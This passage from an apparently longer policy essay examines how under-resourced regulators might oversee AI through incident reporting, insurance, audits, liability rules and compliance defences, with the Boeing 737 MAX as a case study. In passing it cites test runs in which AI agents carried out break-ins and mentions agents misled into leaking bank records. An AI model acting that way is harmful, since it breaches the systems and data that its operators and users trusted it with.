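Incident reports take little work for a regulator to receive, and they can be useful even to a small staff. If five integrators report that their agents became easier to mislead in the same week, an official may notice that all five use the same model, a pattern no single integrator could have seen.

Companies may hide incidents that they are required to report. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if the expected penalty for hiding it is higher than the cost of disclosing it. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. If the state had a 10% chance of otherwise finding out, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, and the company would hide any incident that would cost it more than that in lawsuits and lost customers if disclosed. When a regulator can't investigate, discovery is less likely and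 companies have more reason to hide incidents.

Many incidents go unreported without any intent to hide them. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' internal incident reports with doctors' reviews of patients' medical records. The reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, often because staff hadn't realized they should report them. The inspector general could measure this gap only because doctors had read the records.

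Counting incident reports can mislead a regulator. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, notices eight and reports them all, while another has 40, notices four and reports them all. The second developer looks twice as safe, although it had four times as many incidents. A regulator that punished high numbers would discourage companies from looking for incidents.

Companies may also fail to report at all. In each year of the Gujarat audit experiment, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit, although the law threatened them with closure. Some had shut down or believed they were exempt, and others took the risk. Making the auditors more honest didn't reliably increase the number of plants that filed. Missing reports of AI incidents would be harder to spot, because nobody has a list of the incidents that companies are supposed to report, whereas Gujarat had a list of the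 plants that were supposed to submit an audit.

The regulator could search for omissions by reading a random sample of a company's logs, but it could easily miss serious incidents because they are rare. Anthropic found its three break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Software could do the first search, but someone has to know what it should look for.

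An easier approach is to require reports from both victims and developers. An official without technical training can then match the dates and ask why a report is missing. This fails when the victim doesn't notice the incident, as the bank's customers probably wouldn't.

Making disclosure less risky helps too. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. A similar rule for AI companies would probably produce more reports of near misses. The regulator would have to give up some penalties, but that seems worthwhile because it wouldn't have discovered most of those incidents anyway.

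### Would insurers set the security standard?

An insurer that pays for leaks has a reason to prevent them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes this approach as reducing AI risk by pricing, measuring and mitigating it. In the earlier example, limiting the agent's permissions cuts the yearly chance of a €2 million leak from 3% to 1%. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium is €60,000 without the limits and €20,000 with them. The €40,000 discount should persuade the bank to spend €15,000 on the limits. The insurer could also refuse to cover a bank that hasn't limited its agent's permissions.

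A regulator that made insurance compulsory would mainly have to check that each company had a policy. It would still have to decide how much cover was enough, and whether the exclusions made the policy worthless.

This requires the insurer to know which banks have limited their agents. If it can't tell, and half its customers have done so, it has to charge everyone €40,000. The precaution then doesn't lower a bank's premium, and because the insurer pays for any leak, the bank has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

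Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, has had this problem. In a 2019 study of policies filed with American states, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that some insurers used quite crude pricing formulas, and that the questionnaires for applicants included little about the technology the companies ran. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in a 2021 study that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

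Insurers became stricter after heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Many started to require extra login checks. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaires with their claims and found that those with securely configured systems were much less likely to suffer a successful attack. That suggests insurers can learn which precautions matter, although careful companies may be safer for other reasons. It doesn't prove that insurance made anyone adopt the precautions. Insurers also needed years of claims to learn this, and AI agents haven't produced many claims yet.

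Insurers have so far mostly moved toward excluding AI losses. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to do so. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition, which covers any model that learns from data and can create "content or responses", and so clearly includes the bank's email agent.

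The forms apply to general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that covers a business for injuries and property damage. By July, insurers were increasingly filing to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers go further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if AI is involved.

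The bank may still have cover under another policy. Jones Day (2026) lists several kinds that might pay for AI losses, including cyber insurance for some privacy claims. Older policies didn't mention AI, so whether they covered it was an accident of their wording. Insurers are now adding explicit terms, and Fenwick finds that these exclude AI more often than they include it. A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines it with a security standard and an audit, which is close to what the theory recommends.

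Insurers have good reason to be nervous even if they understand the technology. An insurer with 1,000 banks as customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a €2 million leak, would expect to pay €20 million a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of paying more than €50 million in a year is below one in 10,000. But if all the banks use the same model, one new attack could hit them together. A 1% yearly chance of that has the same average cost, €20 million a year, but the insurer would have to pay €2 billion if it happened.

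Unpredictable courts can also drive insurers away. Ball describes how American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get insurance in the 1980s because nobody could predict jury awards. AI liability is at least as unsettled today as liability for those products was then.

An exclusion leaves the bank with a strong reason to limit what its agent can do, because the bank must pay for any leak itself. The small integrator has only €600,000 in assets, so an exclusion mostly means that its victims won't get paid.

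### Which substitute needs the fewest experts?

The substitutes below are ranked by how much expertise the regulator itself still needs, from least to most. The ranking does not measure how well each one works.

| Substitute | What the regulator still has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory insurance | Set a minimum amount of cover and read the exclusions |
| 2. Incident reporting | Sort the reports, and search logs for incidents that companies left out |
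| 3. Auditors assigned by a neutral body | Choose what to measure, and repeat a sample of the tests |
| 4. Auditors chosen by the company | The same, with more rechecks because auditors have more reason to be lenient |
| 5. Proof written by the company | Find the errors and gaps in every company's argument |

Regulators can start with insurance only if someone is willing to sell it, and making it compulsory now might stop small companies from using AI. A regulator can run incident reporting with few experts, but it needs many to do it well, because searching for omissions could take as much skill as an audit.

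The evidence is strongest for assigned auditors, who are better suited to auditing deployers than developers. A regulator with only ten technical experts would probably benefit most from having them recheck other people's audits. Gujarat repeated only one reading in five, and this, combined with changes to how auditors were chosen and paid, removed most of the false reports.

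## Who answers when the regulator or its auditor gets it wrong?

The regulator usually pays nothing. American and European law mostly protects public regulators from having to compensate people harmed by their mistakes, especially mistakes of judgement. Private certifiers are easier to sue, but their duties can be surprisingly light.

When victims sue, a company may also use a mistaken approval to argue that it did what the regulator wanted. That argument deserves weight only if someone competent examined the risk that caused the harm. Some current AI bills would protect companies on much weaker grounds.

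### When can Americans sue an agency?

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", which broadly means a decision involving policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), victims of air accidents argued that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had carelessly certified planes without inspecting them. They lost because the FAA had chosen to spot-check planes, and the Supreme Court treated the balance between air safety and "finite agency resources" as a policy decision.

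This reasoning works against people harmed by an understaffed AI regulator's failures. An agency with ten testers and a hundred models has to choose which models to test, and the law protects that choice, so the staff shortage that allowed a failure also helps excuse the agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a limit to this protection in *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in 1979. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without getting the test data the law required, and that another had knowingly released a batch that failed the safety standards. The Court unanimously let these claims go ahead because an official who must follow a rule has no policy judgement to protect.

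The family might also have meant that the agency had the data but reached the wrong conclusion. The Court left that claim to a lower court because it depended on whether the officials were making policy choices or just applying scientific standards.

Suppose a law allowed an AI regulator to approve a model only after receiving the results of attack tests. If the regulator approved a model without them, the discretionary function exception probably wouldn't protect it, though victims would still have to show that a private person would be liable for similar conduct. If the regulator had the results but didn't notice that the testers never revised their failed attacks, victims would have a weaker case, particularly if the law only required "appropriate" security. The exception therefore protects a regulator more when it lacks expertise than when it skips a required step.

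### The depositors who sued Germany

The best-known European ruling is the European Court of Justice's *Paul and Others* (2004), usually called *Peter Paul*. Three people had deposits at BVH Bank, which was licensed but didn't belong to a deposit guarantee scheme. The German supervisor examined the bank in 1991, 1995 and 1997 before closing it.

Germany adopted an EU directive on deposit guarantees three years late, so a German court ordered it to pay each depositor the €20,000 the directive would have guaranteed. The depositors had lost more than that and blamed the supervisor for the rest. But under German law, the supervisor acted only in the public interest, so it owed individual depositors nothing.

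The European court held that EU banking law allowed this rule as long as depositors received the guaranteed compensation. The directives were partly meant to protect depositors, but they didn't give them a right to damages for poor supervision. The court noted that several countries had similar rules, which their defenders justified by the complexity of bank supervision and the need to protect several interests at once, including financial stability.

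Germany therefore paid for missing a deadline rather than for poor supervision. As in *Berkovitz*, the claim that worked was one a court could check without second-guessing the supervisor's judgement.

If the Commission's AI Office fails, victims can claim damages from the EU only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give individuals rights. *Peter Paul* suggests that a law's general aim of protecting people isn't enough to meet that test. But the case doesn't settle what happens under the AI Act, and the comparison with banking is imperfect because the Act has no guarantee fund for victims.

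### What does a private certifier have to check?

Notified bodies, the private organisations that certify products under EU law, faced a similar question after a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt had received the company's implants and had them removed after the fraud came to light. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German company it had hired to audit its quality system. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the manufacturer's invoices and delivery notes.

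In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

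Schmitt lost in the German courts, but a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent towards other women. EU lawmakers addressed the underlying problem by requiring unannounced audits of medical device makers at least every five years.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* examines what the ruling means for private certification more widely. The ruling matters for AI because the AI Act also uses notified bodies and generally requires them to carry liability insurance. If courts applied the same standard, a certifier could accept a developer's test report until it saw signs of a problem. But a certifier will seldom see those signs if it never reads an agent's logs, and it may not recognise them if it lacks expertise.

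### Should regulators have to pay?

One argument for protecting regulators is that liability would make them too cautious. Suppose a model would bring €10 million in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing €100 million in harm. The expected harm is €1 million, so approval makes sense. But a regulator liable for the harm would get none of the benefit, and few people would sue it for blocking a good model, so its safest choice would be to refuse approval.

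Lawsuits could also be expensive. According to *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor's liability after Peter Paul* (2005), most European bank failures already seemed to lead to claims against the supervisor. A government can't go bankrupt as easily as a small integrator, so under joint and several liability, taxpayers could pay most of the damages for a company's carelessness.

Democratic control is another reason to protect regulators from liability. Elected politicians decide how much risk to accept and how many inspectors to hire. If a court made the state pay because the AI Office had 38 people in its safety unit instead of 100, the court would in effect be overriding their budget decision.

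But protecting regulators from liability may leave victims with nothing if the company is insolvent, even if the regulator ignored an obvious warning. It also removes a reason for regulators to build expertise, though liability wouldn't necessarily provide one, because in the United States such judgments are usually paid from a general Treasury fund rather than the agency's own budget.

The compromise in *Berkovitz* seems sensible for AI. Regulators would be free to make difficult judgements but could be liable for skipping a mandatory check. This only helps if lawmakers require some checks, such as repeating a sample of a developer's tests before approving a model.

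### Accountability without damages

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is immune from most damages claims, but it still had to answer for its conduct after London Capital & Finance, an investment firm, collapsed in 2019. The government appointed a former appeal court judge, Elizabeth Gloster, to investigate, and her published report found that the authority had not supervised the firm effectively. The government then paid eligible investors 80% of what they had put in, up to £68,000. They did not have to prove negligence in court, but they were compensated only because ministers chose to pay.

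Audit offices can investigate before a disaster. An auditor with no knowledge of language models can count how many models the AI Office itself has tested and how often it has rechecked a company's results. The auditor would need outside experts to judge whether the tests were any good.

Parliaments can question officials, change the law and provide more money. But like everyone else outside the agency, they depend on published findings, and the American testing centre has stopped publishing its safety reports.

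### When approval protects the company

A *compliance defence* protects a company from liability because it met official requirements. In the United States, *pre-emption* can have a similar effect. It occurs when federal law displaces state law, which can include the negligence and product liability rules that victims rely on.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Charles Riegel's claims over a catheter that burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and federal law barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. The Court held that a successful lawsuit would amount to such a requirement. Patients could still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules.

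In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a jury found the drug's warning label inadequate. The FDA had approved the label, but Congress had never barred lawsuits like hers over prescription drugs. The manufacturer also could have strengthened the warning without first getting permission.

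The Court returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer and won $1.25 million because its label carried no cancer warning. The Court ruled against him seven to two, relying partly on *Riegel*, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that states can generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but they can't require different labels.

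| | *Riegel* | *Wyeth* | *Durnell* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statute expressly bar extra state requirements? | Yes | No | Yes, for labels |
| How closely had the agency looked? | Full safety review of the device | No more than "passing attention" to the injection method | Repeatedly found that the weedkiller was unlikely to cause cancer |
| Could the company improve safety without permission? | No, if the change affected safety | Yes, by strengthening the warning | No, if it meant changing the label |
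| Could the victim win? | No | Yes | No |

The outcomes depended mostly on the wording of the statutes, but also on the depth of the review. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on a full device review like the one in *Riegel*. Most new devices get a lighter check for equivalence to something already on sale, which averaged about 20 hours in the 1990s. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and fully approved only 32. The same statute covers both groups, but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court allowed a lawsuit over a device that got the lighter check, because that check hadn't established that the device was safe.

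In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia also argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients a device has helped, while the FDA's experts can weigh both. That is a good reason to defer to an agency that has such experts. In *Wyeth*, the Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their products, and that lawsuits could uncover dangers the agency had missed.

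### What is a weak regulator's approval worth?

In the earlier example, two of ten developers seeking approval had poor security. If a reviewer approved every sound model and caught four out of five poor ones, only about 5% of approved models would have poor security. If the reviewer couldn't tell the difference and approved them all, the share would stay at 20%. A court would then learn nothing about a model's security from the approval, so it should give the approval almost no weight.

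A strong compliance defence would also leave companies with no reason to do more than the regulator can enforce, and a regulator that can't measure a model's resistance to attack can enforce very little.

Supporters of a compliance defence reply that companies won't pay for a voluntary review that does nothing for them, and that the regulator would then lose its best chance to see inside the companies and learn how to test their models. This is a serious objection to giving approval no weight, especially while the regulator is building its expertise. The objection is weaker if approval is compulsory, or if insurers and customers reward it.

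Courts can give approval some weight without treating it as conclusive, as California's new law on independent verification does. Protection could also be limited to what the reviewer examined. Axios described an earlier version of the Californian plan in which companies would be certified for a particular risk, such as children's safety. A children's safety certificate shouldn't help a developer whose model leaks bank records. Certificates also shouldn't protect an untested new version of a model, or a company that hid bad results from the reviewer.

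### The bills in Illinois, Maryland and the Senate

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, comes closest to protecting developers from liability in return for paperwork. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that its frontier model caused if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

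As summarized, the bill doesn't require anyone to find the model safe before the protection applies. There is at least an argument for replacing the jury's judgement with the agency's after 1,200 hours of expert review. It is hard to see why publishing two documents should have the same effect, particularly for the most serious harms.

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), also introduced in February, is more balanced. It would let people sue developers over defective AI systems, but courts would presume that a system wasn't defective if its developer had carried out certain tests and reduced the risks. A victim could still try to prove otherwise. But unless the bill's testing rules are demanding, a developer could qualify for the presumption with a weak test.

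Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license independent verification organisations, so an office of lawyers would have to judge them.

Pre-emption could matter more than any of these. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress barred states from imposing extra "requirements" on approved models, courts could read that word as they did in *Riegel* and *Durnell*, and victims could lose their ordinary negligence claims. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that preserves those claims, and it would be wise to do so until a federal agency can examine models about as thoroughly as the FDA examines heart catheters.

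### How Boeing checked its own plane

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The FAA initially kept some of the MAX's certification work but later delegated most of it, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

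The FAA didn't understand how powerful the software had become. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, it extended the software to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far each time it activated. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change. An international panel of aviation regulators later concluded that the FAA couldn't assess Boeing's work independently because of its limited involvement and "inadequate awareness" of MCAS.

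The FAA's decisions after the first crash are harder to blame on ignorance. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the analysis.

Boeing, not the FAA, paid the penalty and compensation. In a 2021 settlement of a criminal fraud charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. About $1.8 billion of that went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and the rest to the government as a penalty. Families also sued Boeing, which the FAA's certificate didn't prevent. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

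In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS, and required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The law also restricts the FAA from delegating work on new critical features until it has reviewed them, and penalises managers who pressure those employees. The FAA had already taken over the final check of each new MAX, and it began returning part of that job to Boeing in 2025. The reforms didn't fix Boeing's factories, and in January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts.

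### Where aviation differs from AI

The FAA delegated work that its own engineers knew how to do. If Boeing had described MCAS accurately, those engineers could have asked why it relied on one sensor. The FAA could also take the work back when it lost confidence in Boeing. An AI regulator that has never had such engineers isn't really delegating, because it can't independently check the developer's work and couldn't easily take it over.

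Plane designs also change slowly, and manufacturers need approval for significant changes. A developer can update an AI model overnight, so a version that leaks a bank's records may be one that nobody tested.

Plane crashes are almost impossible to hide. Flight recorders preserve evidence, official investigators examine it, and foreign regulators can act on their own, as China did when it grounded the MAX two days before the United States. A leak from an email agent, by contrast, may go unnoticed, and outside investigators may depend on the company for access.

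AI regulators have an easier job than the FAA in one respect, because they can attack a copy of a model thousands of times in a properly isolated system without risking anyone's life. The FAA can't crash airliners to test them.
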